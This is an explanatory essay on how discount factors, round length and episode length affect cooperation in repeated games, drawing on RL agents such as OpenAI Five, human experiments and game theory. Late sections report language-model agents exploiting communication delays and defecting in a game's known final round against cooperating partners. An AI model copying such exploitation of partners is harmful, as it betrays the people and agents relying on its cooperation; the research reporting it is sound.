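In video games, it is easy to overlook how much time a per-step discount covers. Many game-playing agents use frame-skip, choosing an action only every few frames and typically repeating it in between. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) reports that the original program for Atari games acted on every fourth frame to save computation. Later researchers got better results in some games by skipping up to 180 frames.

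If a decision covers d frames and γ is the discount per frame, the discount per decision is γᵈ. With γ = 0.99 and d = 4, that is about 0.961, which gives a horizon of about 25 decisions, or 100 frames. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues prove that a fixed policy keeps exactly the same value under this conversion. But if an engineer keeps the discount per decision at 0.99 whatever the frame-skip, the horizon is 400 frames with a frame-skip of 4 and 18,000 frames with a frame-skip of 180. At 60 frames a second, those horizons last about seven seconds and five minutes.

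A longer frame-skip and a lower γ both reduce the number of decisions within the horizon. But lowering γ changes how much later rewards count, whereas frame-skip leaves the objective unchanged and limits how often the agent can change its action. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues compared the two on Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings a two-part arm above a given height as quickly as possible. The task originally had no discounting. Lowering γ to 0.99 helped the agent finish in 95.6 steps, an improvement of 11.8, but keeping γ at 1 and repeating each action five times worked even better.

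OpenAI Five, a system of five neural networks that beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, is unusual because its developers reported the discount in seconds. The game runs at 30 frames a second and the system acted on every fourth frame, so a step lasted 0.133 seconds and a 45-minute game took about 20,000 steps. In a progress report, OpenAI (2018) described raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training. This lengthened the half-life of a reward, the delay after which it has half its weight, from 46 seconds to five minutes. The half-life is about 0.69 times the effective horizon.

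Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure the horizon as the length of a step divided by 1 − γ, as Tallec and colleagues do. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a still higher γ of 1 − 1/6300. These values of γ are nearly identical, but the horizons differ clearly when converted to time.

| γ per step | Effective horizon in game time | Half-life in game time | Where reported |
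|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 67 seconds | 46 seconds | OpenAI |
| 0.9993 | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | Berner and colleagues |
| 0.9997 | 7 minutes | 5 minutes | OpenAI |
| 0.99984 | 14 minutes | 10 minutes | *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* |

Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent with a three-minute horizon and continued training it with longer ones. Its win rate kept rising up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, but each increase in horizon helped less than the one before.

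Converting half-lives to seconds also lets us compare systems. OpenAI noted that the longest half-life was half a second in the paper that introduced PPO and 4.4 seconds in the paper on Rainbow, a system for Atari games. A γ of 0.99 always gives a half-life of 69 steps, which lasts about half a second if each step takes 7 milliseconds and nearly five seconds if each takes 67 milliseconds.

Even the seconds in the table are measured on the game's clock. Berner and colleagues ran the training games at about half speed because this let them run slightly more than twice as many in parallel. A three-minute horizon therefore took about six minutes of real time during training and three minutes in a match against people. The agent's discount per step was the same in both, and so was the weight it gave any event in the game.

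### What a speed-up leaves unchanged

The table below shows what happens when an interaction runs s times faster, so that the time between rounds falls from Δ to Δ/s. Each row assumes that only one quantity limits how much the future counts. A round takes N steps at either speed.

| Quantity held fixed | Weight on the next round | Number of rounds that count |
|---|---|---|
| Time preference per second, r | Rises from exp(−rΔ) to exp(−rΔ/s) | About s times as many |
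| Risk of ending per second, h | Rises from exp(−hΔ) to exp(−hΔ/s) | About s times as many |
| Risk of ending per round, w | Stays at 1 − w | Stays at 1/w |
| Training discount per step, γ | Stays at γᴺ | Stays at 1/(1−γᴺ) |
| Episode length in steps | Stays at 1 until the last round, then 0 | Unchanged |
| Episode length in seconds | Stays at 1 until the last round, then 0 | s times as many |

Multiplying by s in the rows for r and h is accurate when the weight is already close to 1. For example, a tenfold speed-up from a weight of 0.95 raises the number of rounds that count from 20 to about 195, close to the 200 that multiplying by 10 gives.

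Fitting more rounds into an episode of fixed length adds rewards to the total but doesn't by itself make cooperation an equilibrium. If the players know which round is last, the argument against cooperation in a ten-round game applies equally to a ten-thousand-round game.

Suppose the weight on the next round is 0.4, too low for grim trigger to sustain cooperation, and the interaction becomes ten times faster. If the whole discount came from time preference per second, the weight rises to 0.91, which is high enough. If it came from γ or from a risk that the game ends in each round, the weight remains 0.4.

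In practice, δ often has more than one source. A δ of 0.4, for example, could be the product of a training discount of 0.6 and a 2/3 chance that the partner stays until the next day's round. Playing ten rounds a day would raise the chance that the partner stays until the next round to 0.96, and δ to 0.58, which is enough for grim trigger but not for tit-for-tat. Playing even faster couldn't raise δ above 0.6, which is still too low for tit-for-tat. Even where shorter rounds do raise δ, whether the players cooperate more also depends on how well they can observe each other, which the next section covers.

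### Minds that discount in their own time

A fast mind might also discount according to how long a wait feels. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) considers this kind of impatience in uploads, software copies of human brains that could run many times faster than the originals. To a fast upload, the outside world would seem sluggish and interest rates would seem smaller, so investing in the future would be less attractive "for a given set of values". The upload would earn the same interest each year but experience a much longer wait for it.

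Let ρ be time preference per year of experienced time, and let the mind run s times faster than a human. A gap of Δ calendar years between rounds then feels like sΔ years, so

δ = exp(−ρsΔ)

If the mind's partners run equally fast and the rounds speed up with them, the gap shrinks to Δ/s and s cancels. Two uploads running at a thousand times human speed would trade a thousand times as often as two people, and each would put the same weight on the next trade as a person does. An agent with a fixed γ per step gives the same result, because experienced time and step count both speed up with the rounds.

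The speeds don't cancel when a fast mind deals with a slow partner. An upload running at a thousand times human speed might discount at 5 percent per experienced year. A day's wait for a human partner would feel like 2.7 years, which gives δ ≈ 0.87. A week's wait would feel like 19 years and give δ ≈ 0.38. The upload could sustain cooperation with someone it deals with daily, but grim trigger would not deter it from exploiting someone it deals with weekly. The cutoff is a gap of about five days between interactions.

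Hanson argued that if faster uploads can grow their wealth correspondingly faster, market interest rates should rise with their speed, and slower people would then be much more tempted to save. In a later interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he guessed that such an economy might double roughly every month instead of every 15 years, and that these minds would typically run at about a thousand times human speed. They would then experience about a century per doubling.

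This affects cooperation because a trader who could invest money received today often uses the interest rate as r. At 5 percent a year, grim trigger needs at least one round every 13.9 years. If money doubles every month, a payoff that arrives a month late is worth half as much, and grim trigger needs at least one round a month. If the economy and trade speed up by the same factor, r rises and Δ falls by that factor, so rΔ and therefore δ stay the same.

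Some reasons to discount would still depend on calendar time. Faster thinking doesn't make a power failure or a partner's bankruptcy more likely in a given month. If the agents also trade faster, less of that risk falls between one round and the next, so δ rises. An upload's impatience also need not stay at the human level. Hanson expected cheap copying to subject human values to Darwinian selection again, so ρ might change over generations of copies.

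## Does faster interaction lead to more cooperation among players who do value the future?

When players discount by elapsed time, shorter rounds raise δ, which should help them cooperate. In laboratory experiments, people who can respond to each other within a second do cooperate far more than people who have to wait. But in those experiments each player sees exactly what the other is doing. If players see only noisy signs of each other's behaviour, a shorter round gives them less evidence, and cooperation can become impossible even for very patient players.

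### People who can respond at once

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had students at the University of California, Santa Cruz play the prisoner's dilemma in 60-second matches, with a new randomly chosen partner for each match. They compared three versions:

- **Continuous.** Players could switch between cooperation and defection at any moment, and each saw the other's current choice almost immediately. Payoffs built up throughout the minute.
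- **Eight rounds.** The minute consisted of eight rounds of 7.5 seconds, and players saw their partner's choice only at the end of each round.
- **One-shot.** Only the choices in force at the end of the minute counted, and players saw their partner's choice only then.

A match offered the same possible earnings in all three versions, and every second counted equally. These players therefore had reason to care about the whole match, and only the speed of response varied.

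Full mutual cooperation earned 10 points, and a player who was exploited throughout earned nothing. The payoff was either 14 or 18 for exploiting a cooperator and either 4 or 8 for mutual defection, which gave four versions of the dilemma. The table shows the share of time the median pair spent in mutual cooperation in the last 20 of 32 matches, when behaviour had settled.

| Payoff for exploiting | Payoff for mutual defection | Continuous | Eight rounds | One-shot |
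|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| All four together | | 89% | 25% | 0% |

With eight rounds, pairs cooperated for about 30 percent of the match on average, but few pairs were near that average. Many never cooperated, and about a third cooperated for at least three quarters of the match.

The continuous matches began with randomly assigned actions, yet most pairs reached mutual cooperation within a few seconds and kept it up until just before the end. When one player defected, the other typically followed about 0.6 seconds later. Players who defected before the last ten seconds went back to cooperating in 82 percent of cases.

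Friedman and Oprea then varied the number of rounds in a minute from 2 to 60, using only the payoffs of 18 and 4. With two or four rounds, the median pair did not cooperate. With more rounds, cooperation rose almost linearly as the rounds got shorter, and with 60 one-second rounds it came close to the continuous level.

### Why the known ending did so little damage

Both players knew when each match would end. Exact maximisers should therefore defect from the start, whether the minute has two rounds or 60, by the same backward reasoning that rules out cooperation in a ten-round game. Friedman and Oprea explain the result with a weaker standard, the ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. They adapt Radner's 1986 argument about long but finite games.

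Suppose your partner plans to cooperate until some moment and then defect, and each of you needs a time τ to respond to a defection, measured as a fraction of the match. Your best plan is to defect just before your partner does. If you plan to cooperate to the end instead, you lose

(x + y − 10)τ

where x is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator and y the payoff for mutual defection. You miss the extra x − 10 that you could have earned before your partner responded, and you get 0 instead of y until you respond yourself. The loss doesn't depend on when your partner planned to defect.

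With payoffs of 18 and 4, the loss from waiting is 12τ, which is 6 points with two rounds, 1.5 with eight and 0.2 with 60. With 60 rounds, a player who defects half a match before the partner would have loses much more, about 2.9 points. The students earned five cents a point, so in the 60-round match a player who didn't know the partner's plan risked about one cent by waiting and up to fifteen by defecting half a match early.

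If players' planned defection times are spread evenly over the last part of the match, the median share of mutual cooperation should be

1 − √2 · xτ/(10 − y)

For payoffs of 18 and 4, the formula predicts 93 percent cooperation with 60 rounds, 72 percent with 15, 47 percent with eight and none with four or two. The observed medians were close to these predictions. Friedman and Oprea chose this family of near-equilibria partly because it resembled what students did in the earlier sessions, and they acknowledge that the game has many other near-equilibria. The sessions with 2 to 60 rounds were a fairer test because they took place after the formula was developed.

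The explanation requires players who let small gains go. An agent that maximises exactly would still defect first, even for a single extra cent.

### Fixed and random endings

*Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2011) tested whether people cooperate more when a match ends at a random time instead of a fixed one. The 192 students, mostly from the University of Bologna, could change their action every 0.16 seconds. Matches lasted either exactly 20 or 60 seconds, or a random time with the same expected length, and nobody met the same partner twice. The table gives the share of time that individual players cooperated, with the median in brackets. These figures include time when a player cooperated but their partner didn't, so they aren't directly comparable with the rates of mutual cooperation above.

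| Expected length | Fixed ending | Random ending |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 65.5% (84.0%) | 66.9% (84.8%) |
| 20 seconds | 63.3% (79.2%) | 52.3% (47.0%) |

The fixed ending made no significant difference to cooperation in the 60-second matches, and in the 20-second matches people cooperated more when they knew when the match would end. Dal Bó (2005) had instead found more cooperation with random endings, in slower games with an expected length of two or four rounds.

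The fixed ending did change when people cooperated. In the 60-second matches, 82.5 percent of players began by cooperating, but only 18.1 percent were still cooperating at the end. With a random ending, the figures were 75.1 and 64.9 percent. With the fixed ending, players defected later as they gained experience, on average 5.8 seconds before the end in the first eight matches and 3.4 seconds in the last seven. If they were learning to reason backwards from the end, they should have defected earlier.

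The matches with random endings also test the theory of δ. Bigoni and colleagues calculate that, if players take a second to react, the payoffs allow cooperation whenever δ is above 1/2, which means an expected length of more than two seconds. The matches had expected lengths of 20 and 60 seconds, so δ was about 0.95 and 0.98 per second, far above the threshold. Yet median cooperation was 47 percent in the shorter matches and 85 percent in the longer ones. As in the experiments with a computer that played grim trigger, people cooperated more when the expected future was longer, but they did not switch at the theoretical threshold.

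### When players see only signs of defection

Everyone in these experiments could see a defection as soon as it took effect. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) showed how the argument for faster interaction changes when players observe each other less clearly.

Let π be the amount by which mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection, and g the further amount that a lone defector gains, both per unit of time. Let r be the interest rate at which players discount and t the length of a round. If players see each other's actions exactly, grim trigger supports cooperation when

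r·t ≤ ln(1 + π/g)

In the standard game, π and g are both 2, which gives the previous section's limit of ln 2. Halving the length of a round has the same effect as halving the interest rate. Reporting each player's moves sooner has the same effect, because it also shortens the wait between a defection and its punishment.

Now suppose that players see only a shared report at the end of each round, which is either good or bad. A bad report has probability p if both cooperated and a higher probability q if one defected. To deter defection, the players have to respond to bad reports with punishment, at least some of the time. But some bad reports arrive when both have cooperated, so honest partners sometimes end up punishing each other. If players are patient enough, the best average payoff they can get from a scheme that treats them alike is

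v = π − g/(l − 1)

Here v is measured above the payoff from mutual defection, and the likelihood ratio l = q/p is how many times more likely a bad report is after a defection than after cooperation.

The formula follows from balancing the gain from defecting, g, against the expected punishment. Defecting raises the chance of a bad report by q − p, so the loss that follows a bad report must average g/(q − p) to offset the gain. Partners who both cooperate still suffer that loss with probability p in every round, so they lose gp/(q − p) per round on average, which equals g/(l − 1).

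For example, suppose a bad report has a 10 percent chance after cooperation and a 40 percent chance after a defection by one player. Then l = 4, and the partners lose 2/3 of a point per round in the standard game. They average 2.33 points instead of 3, provided δ is at least about 0.83. Better evidence would improve this average by raising l, but raising δ further would not, because the interest rate doesn't appear in the formula.

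The length of a round affects l, and this is how speed can destroy cooperation. Suppose two partners work on a project that produces an average of four successes a day if both make an effort and one a day if either shirks. The strongest sign of shirking is a round without any success. The chance of such a round, with t in days, is exp(−4t) if both cooperate and exp(−t) if one defects, so l = exp(3t). With π and g both equal to 2 per day and a very low interest rate, the formula gives:

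| Length of a round | Likelihood ratio l | Cost of monitoring | Value of cooperation above mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20.1 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| 12 hours | 4.5 | 0.57 | 1.43 |
| 6 hours | 2.1 | 1.79 | 0.21 |
| 1 hour | 1.13 | 15 | none |

Partners who both work hard often go an hour without a success but rarely a whole day, so only the longer gap is strong evidence that someone shirked. Punishing every hour without a success would destroy more value than cooperation creates. When periods are shorter than about five and a half hours, punishing those without a success can't support cooperation, however patient the partners are.

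Signals of trouble work better in short rounds. Suppose customers complain about once a day if both partners cooperate and four times a day if one defects. A complaint is about four times as likely after a defection however short the round is, so l stays near 4 and cooperation is still worth about 1.33 more than mutual defection. With such signals, short rounds allow some cooperation, though less than exact observation would.

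### Why later reports can help

Players who can't observe each other's actions exactly may do better if they receive reports on those actions later. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce show that, at low interest rates, releasing reports in batches of four can cut the loss from imperfect monitoring to a quarter.

The players punish only when all four reports in a batch are bad. One defection makes that event l times as likely, just as it makes a single bad report l times as likely. The same threat therefore deters a defection in any of the four rounds, and the partners bear its cost once per batch instead of once per round. The average payoff becomes

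v = π − g/(4(l − 1))

In the example with chances of 10 and 40 percent, the loss falls from 0.67 to 0.17 points per round. The scheme also deters defecting in all four rounds, which multiplies the gain by 4 but the chance of four bad reports by 256.

The interest rate has to be low because the punishment is rare. Four bad reports in a row happen by chance once in 10,000 batches, and a single defection raises that probability only to four in 10,000. The loss from ending the relationship must therefore be more than 3,000 times the gain from one defection, which requires a δ of about 0.9997.

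The players must also not see the reports early. Otherwise, a player who saw a good first report would know that this batch could no longer lead to punishment, and could safely defect in the remaining three rounds.

### Two firms that see only the market price

Cooperation can fail completely when evidence arrives as a steady stream of noise, as Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, prove. In their model, two firms sell the same product. They would earn more if both held back output to keep the price up, but each would gain by secretly producing more. Neither sees the other's output. They see only a price that depends on their total output and on random shocks. Three assumptions matter:

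- New information arrives continuously and noisily, without sudden events.
- The firms can change their output quickly in response.
- The information depends only on total output, so it doesn't reveal which firm produced more.

As the time between output decisions shrinks to zero, the highest profit the firms can sustain falls to what they would earn in a single round without cooperation. The same holds if they treat each other differently, take turns or pay each other compensation, as long as the amount of money they can destroy as a punishment is limited.

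The reason is that false alarms become more frequent. If a round becomes a quarter as long, a firm gains a quarter as much by cheating in it, so a smaller expected punishment is enough to deter cheating. But the price over a shorter round is also noisier, so the false alarms from a test that deters cheating fall only by about half per round. With four times as many rounds, the firms start about twice as many needless price wars per year. As rounds get shorter still, the price wars cancel everything the firms gain from holding back.

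Sannikov and Skrzypacz give an example with an interest rate of 10 percent a year. If the firms split the monopoly profit, each would earn 12.5 percent more than without collusion. But if they can change output 100 times a year, collusion can raise their profits by at most 1.5 percent. Very long rounds also make collusion difficult, because a firm can cheat for a long time before its rival responds. The most profitable round length is therefore in between.

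If the length of a round stays fixed and the interest rate falls towards zero, the firms can get arbitrarily close to full collusion. Patience therefore still helps these firms, but shorter rounds hurt them because each round gives them less evidence.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz point to a cartel that sold lysine, an amino acid. Its members first agreed on a target price, but when prices were low they blamed one another and couldn't tell who had oversold. They then had a trade association collect each company's sales figures every month, and a company that had sold too much had to buy from those that had sold too little. With monthly figures, the cartel had more evidence each time it checked and could tell who had oversold, so two of the three assumptions no longer held.

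The result also applies to partners who share the proceeds of a joint project but can't see each other's effort. If the proceeds depend only on their total effort plus continuous noise, and the cost of effort rises in a regular way, partners who can adjust quickly do no better than they would in a single round.

### How much evidence patience needs

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derive a limit on cooperation that applies to any kind of noisy monitoring. In any equilibrium, and for any way of deviating from it,

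gain from deviating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance]

The gain is how much a player would raise their average stage-game payoff by deviating. Detectability is the squared proportional change that the deviation causes in each signal's probability, averaged over the signals. Payoff variance measures how much the player's payoff varies over the course of play. If this variance is small, good behaviour can't earn much more than bad behaviour. A high δ can make up for weak evidence, and vice versa.

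They apply the bound to a prisoner's dilemma that pays 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 2 to a lone defector and −1 to the player exploited. Each player's action produces its own signal, which is correct with probability a. The share of play spent in mutual cooperation, with later rounds discounted, can then be at most

1 − (2/5) × (1 − δ)/δ × a(1 − a)/(2a − 1)²

or zero if this is negative. With δ = 0.9 and signals that are correct 60 percent of the time, the limit is 73 percent. If the signals are correct only 55 percent of the time, the limit is zero, but raising δ to 0.99 brings it back up to 90 percent. These are ceilings, and players may cooperate less.

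If each round is divided into four and information arrives at a constant rate, detectability in each shorter round is about a quarter of what it was, which reduces the signals' accuracy from 60 to about 55 percent. Meanwhile, δ rises from 0.9 to about 0.974. The limit on mutual cooperation is then 74 percent, almost the same as before. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that this holds generally for very short rounds because detectability and 1 − δ shrink in the same proportion. The limit therefore depends on the interest rate per unit of clock time relative to the rate at which information arrives.

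In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model, by contrast, fast interaction makes cooperation impossible. The outcome depends on whether the evidence identifies the defector. Sugaya and Wolitzky also show that players can sustain almost any payoffs that improve on the one-round equilibrium when detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ, assuming that a separate signal reports on each player and that no signal is extremely rare. Players can then punish a suspect by shifting payoffs to the partner, which doesn't reduce the total payoff. The firms in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model see only the total, so they can't tell whom to punish and have to punish both.

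Faster interaction helps cooperation when everyone can see who defected, because the defector has less time to profit before the others respond. It hurts when players have to judge each round on too little evidence, especially if the evidence doesn't show who defected. If players get a separate but noisy signal about each player, very short rounds make little difference.

All of this assumes that only the players' decisions speed up, while evidence keeps arriving at the same rate per hour. If the project ran 24 times faster and produced 96 successes a day instead of four, an hour would contain as much evidence as a day did before. Shorter rounds would then raise δ without weakening the evidence in each round.

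### Language models with delayed responses

*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) reports an experiment that varied how quickly two language-model agents could respond to each other. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 simulated seconds, choosing an action every second. A change of action took effect, and became visible to the other agent, after a fixed delay of 0 to 20 seconds. The prompt described the delay and instructed the agents to maximise their own reward, without suggesting that they exploit the delay. The experiment used GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, with ten trials for each delay, and measured behaviour over the last 20 seconds.

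For both models, mutual cooperation was highest without a delay, fell substantially at delays of 5 or 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 or 20. The share of time in which one agent exploited the other rose and then fell, while mutual defection hardly changed.

The fall in cooperation at moderate delays fits the results with people. A defector earns more when retaliation comes later, and in one trial with a 5-second delay an agent took its partner's failure to retaliate as a sign of patience and defected again. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery at long delays to the agents' habit of returning to cooperation soon after a defection. They argue that retaliation then arrives so late that fewer chains of exploitation and counter-exploitation develop. A simple simulation reproduced the U shape with agents that usually copied their partner's last visible action and otherwise defected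 with a probability that increased with the delay.

The set-up may also have contributed to the recovery. With a 20-second delay, a decision to defect takes effect after 20 seconds and the partner's retaliation after 40 at the earliest, so a 60-second game leaves little time for repeated retaliation. The agents also saw only the last 15 seconds of history, so they could no longer see the original defection when the retaliation arrived. Testing longer games with a longer visible history would show whether cooperation still recovers.

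The prompts also gave the agents highly agreeable, highly neurotic and not at all conscientious personalities. Nishimoto and colleagues think the agents quickly returned to cooperation because they were highly agreeable, so less agreeable agents might not return to cooperation at long delays.

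## Why can a short training episode remove the shadow of the future?

The players in the last section all gave weight to later rounds. A learning agent does this only if training has rewarded it for doing so, and the training objective adds up rewards only until the episode ends. If every episode ends after one round, the objective includes no rewards from later rounds, however high γ is and however fast the rounds are played after training.

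### Episodes of one round

Suppose an agent learns the standard prisoner's dilemma in episodes of one round, and each round takes one step. The return is then R(0), the payoff of that round. The value of γ does not affect this return, because γ only shrinks rewards that arrive after the first step.

In a single round, defecting earns at least one point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. An algorithm that makes higher-scoring actions more frequent will therefore move the agent towards defection, even with γ = 1.

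How often the agent plays after training doesn't enter the calculation either. Suppose the trained agent meets a copy of itself 1,000 times a day. Two copies that always cooperated would earn 3,000 points each per day, and two that always defected would earn 1,000 each. But training compared only the payoffs from single rounds, 5 with 3 and 1 with 0, and never these daily totals.

### What the end of an episode changes

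The end of an episode cuts off the sum of rewards. It usually also wipes the partner's memory or brings in a new partner, and it keeps the agent from experiencing anything that would have happened later, such as a long punishment. These effects are separate, so an engineer who removes one may leave the others in place.

When an episode ends only because it reached a time limit, bootstrapping replaces the rewards cut from the sum with an estimate of them, as *Fair collaborative vehicle routing* (2023) does for bargaining capped at ten rounds. But if the agent's partner remembers nothing after each reset, defecting just before the reset earns 5 instead of 3 and doesn't reduce later rewards. Even a perfect estimate of those rewards then gives the agent no reason to cooperate in that round.

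The reverse can also happen, when the agent's return counts only rewards within an episode but its partner remembers it from one episode to the next. A defection then lowers the agent's returns in later episodes. Whether that changes what the agent learns depends on how influence carries over between episodes, which a later section covers.

A policy learns only from situations that come up in training. Against grim trigger, an agent in four-round episodes experiences at most three rounds of punishment, and an agent in one-round episodes experiences none. An agent trained on single rounds learns to defect in the opening round, but its training never includes a second round or a partner who has just retaliated. If it meets these situations after training, its behaviour depends on how the policy generalises.

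### Agents that can count the rounds

Now let each episode last T rounds, with γ = 1, so that every round counts in full. Suppose the agent knows the round number and its partner always plays grim trigger. The best plan is to cooperate for T − 1 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 3(T − 1) + 5, or 3T + 2. In a ten-round episode that is 32 points, against 30 for cooperating throughout. Defecting one round earlier would lower the total by 2 points, because the last two rounds would earn 5 and 1 instead of 3 and 5.

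If the partner is learning too, training can reproduce the backward reasoning that rules out cooperation in a game of known length. Once both agents have learned to defect in round ten, the first to defect in round nine gains 2 points, and the same is then true of each earlier round in turn. If defection spreads back to round one, each agent ends up with 10 points instead of 30. Jiralerspong and Gidel (2023), in *AI4GCC*, raise this problem about a competition in which reinforcement-learning agents negotiate climate policy for simulated countries.

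Garrido-Merchán adds that this unravelling requires the stage game to have only one equilibrium. If it has several, players can promise to play a good equilibrium in the last round if everyone cooperates and threaten to play a bad one otherwise, which can support cooperation in earlier rounds. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so players cannot make this threat.

Cooperation between learning agents may take a long time to unravel. An agent that starts defecting one round earlier gains 2 points out of about 30, and only once its partner has changed its behaviour. Nachbar, in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread. Cooperation was eventually exploited and died out, but partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first. A training run that stops during such a period will produce agents that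 cooperate for most of the episode, though longer training could still undo that cooperation.

Language models that know when a game will end often cooperate less as the end approaches. In one trial in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), a Mixtral agent defected in the last round of a three-round prisoner's dilemma, although its partner had cooperated in both earlier rounds. The agent explained that "there are no future rounds to consider for reciprocity". *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports a more gradual change in a game where each agent chooses a number and higher numbers are less cooperative. The agent chose 3.75 while cooperating, then moved to 4.5 in round nine and to 5.25, the choice that maximised its own profit, in the final round. These agents were responding to information about the game they were in, so the results show that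 current models can use a known ending, but not what training on fixed-length episodes would do to a model.

Economists have long tried to explain why people cooperate even in games of known length. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) shows that uncertainty about the other player's options, motives or behaviour can be reason enough to cooperate. For example, a player who thinks the partner may be committed to tit-for-tat has a reason to cooperate early on, to keep the partner cooperating.

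A designer can create this kind of uncertainty by choosing which partners the agent meets after each reset. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), learning agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, half the time with another learner and half the time with a simple fixed policy drawn at random for the episode. They ended up cooperating. Agents trained only with other learners ended up defecting, as did agents told which partner they faced. The paper attributes this to the mix of partners, which leads agents to learn to work out whom they are playing from the moves in each episode. So the effect of replacing the partner between episodes depends partly on who the possible replacements are.

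### Agents that cannot count the rounds

An agent that can't tell one round from another can't choose to defect only in the last one. If training makes it more likely to defect in round ten, it also becomes more likely to defect in round one, where the punishment lasts longest.

Against a partner who plays grim trigger in episodes of T rounds with γ = 1, an agent that always cooperates earns 3T, and one that always defects earns 5 + (T − 1), or T + 4. The two totals are equal at T = 2, and always cooperating earns more from T = 3 onward.

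Most learning algorithms change a policy in small steps, however, so it is also worth asking what happens to a cooperative agent that starts to defect occasionally. Let d be a small chance of defecting in any round in which the partner is still cooperating. Suppose too that the agent can see when its partner is punishing it and then defects for the rest of the episode, which is the best reply. If its first defection comes in round k, it gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each of the T − k remaining rounds. The change in its return is therefore

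2 − 2(T − k)

Adding this up over all T rounds in which the defection might occur gives 2T − T(T − 1), or T(3 − T). When d is small, the expected return is about

3T + d · T(3 − T)

On average, (T − 1)/2 rounds remain after a randomly timed defection. The gain and the loss balance when that average is one round, so at T = 3. In the infinitely repeated game, they balance at δ = 1/2, where the weights on the later rounds also add up to 1.

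| Rounds per episode, T | Always cooperate | Always defect | Defect only in the last round | Change in return per unit of d, near full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | +2 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 14 | −4 |
| 10 | 30 | 14 | 32 | −70 |

With two rounds, learning moves a cooperative agent towards defection. If d is the agent's chance of defecting in each round, its exact return is 6 + 2d(1 − d). This is highest at d = 1/2, so against a fixed partner the drift stops there. With three rounds, the return is 9 − 4d² + 2d³. Larger values of d lower it, but a very small d barely changes it, so training does little to correct an accidental drift away from full cooperation. From four rounds on, even a small chance of defecting lowers the return, so training favours cooperation. With ten rounds, a 1 percent chance of defecting in each round lowers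 the return by about 0.7 points per episode.

These numbers depend on what the agent does while its partner is punishing it. If it keeps cooperating and gets 0 instead of 1, it loses more by defecting, and the factor T(3 − T) becomes T(7 − 3T)/2. The new factor is +1 at two rounds and −3 at three, so three rounds are enough to favour cooperation.

Discounting requires longer episodes. At γ = 1/2, no finite episode is long enough, because the weights on the remaining rounds always add up to less than 1.

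The calculation also assumes that the partner already plays grim trigger, so it shows only whether training would preserve cooperation once the partner punishes defection. If two agents both start from random behaviour, neither has such a partner, and each may learn to defect before the other learns to punish.

An agent may be able to track the round number even if nobody provides it. A network with memory can keep a tally, and a language model can count the rounds in the transcript it reads. If every training episode has ten rounds, a transcript showing nine finished rounds always means that the next round is the last. Training can then teach the agent to defect at that point, even if no prompt mentioned a limit.

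### How much memory it takes to exploit the ending

In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Neyman showed that players can cooperate in a game of known length if the complexity of their strategies is limited. The players remain perfectly selfish and fully informed, and the limit may be very high.

He measures complexity with finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the partner's move determines the next state. Grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing. But cooperating for T − 1 rounds and then defecting takes T states, because the machine needs a different state for each round. If it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat the same moves and never reach the defection.

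Suppose two players play ten rounds, each using a machine with at most nine states. Against grim trigger, a machine this size that hasn't defected by round nine never will. Defecting first in round nine earns 5 and then 1, the same 6 points as cooperating in both of the last two rounds. Defecting earlier earns less. Neither player can gain by switching from grim trigger, so it is an equilibrium for both to play it, and they cooperate in all ten rounds. With a tenth state, a player could defect only in the last round and gain 2 points.

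Neyman's theorem covers much larger machines. *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman's survey of this work, states that for any whole number k, if the game is long enough and both players' limits lie between T^(1/k) and T^k, some equilibrium gives payoffs within 1/k of full cooperation. With k = 3 and 1,000 rounds, the upper limit would be a billion states, if 1,000 rounds is long enough for the theorem to apply. Machines of that size can easily count to 1,000, but a limit can still stop them from exploiting the ending if the cooperative strategy uses up most of the states, for instance because it follows a long pattern of moves that the partner checks.

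The survey also reports a later result that requires a limit only on the smaller machine, whose size must grow with the length of the game, T, but more slowly than exponentially. If both machines can be exponentially large in T, the limit no longer matters and every equilibrium leads to defection in every round.

According to Nachbar, a restriction on strategies also explains why cooperation succeeded in a well-known simulation by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. With the strategies that the simulation allowed, there were many equilibria with pure cooperation and none with pure defection.

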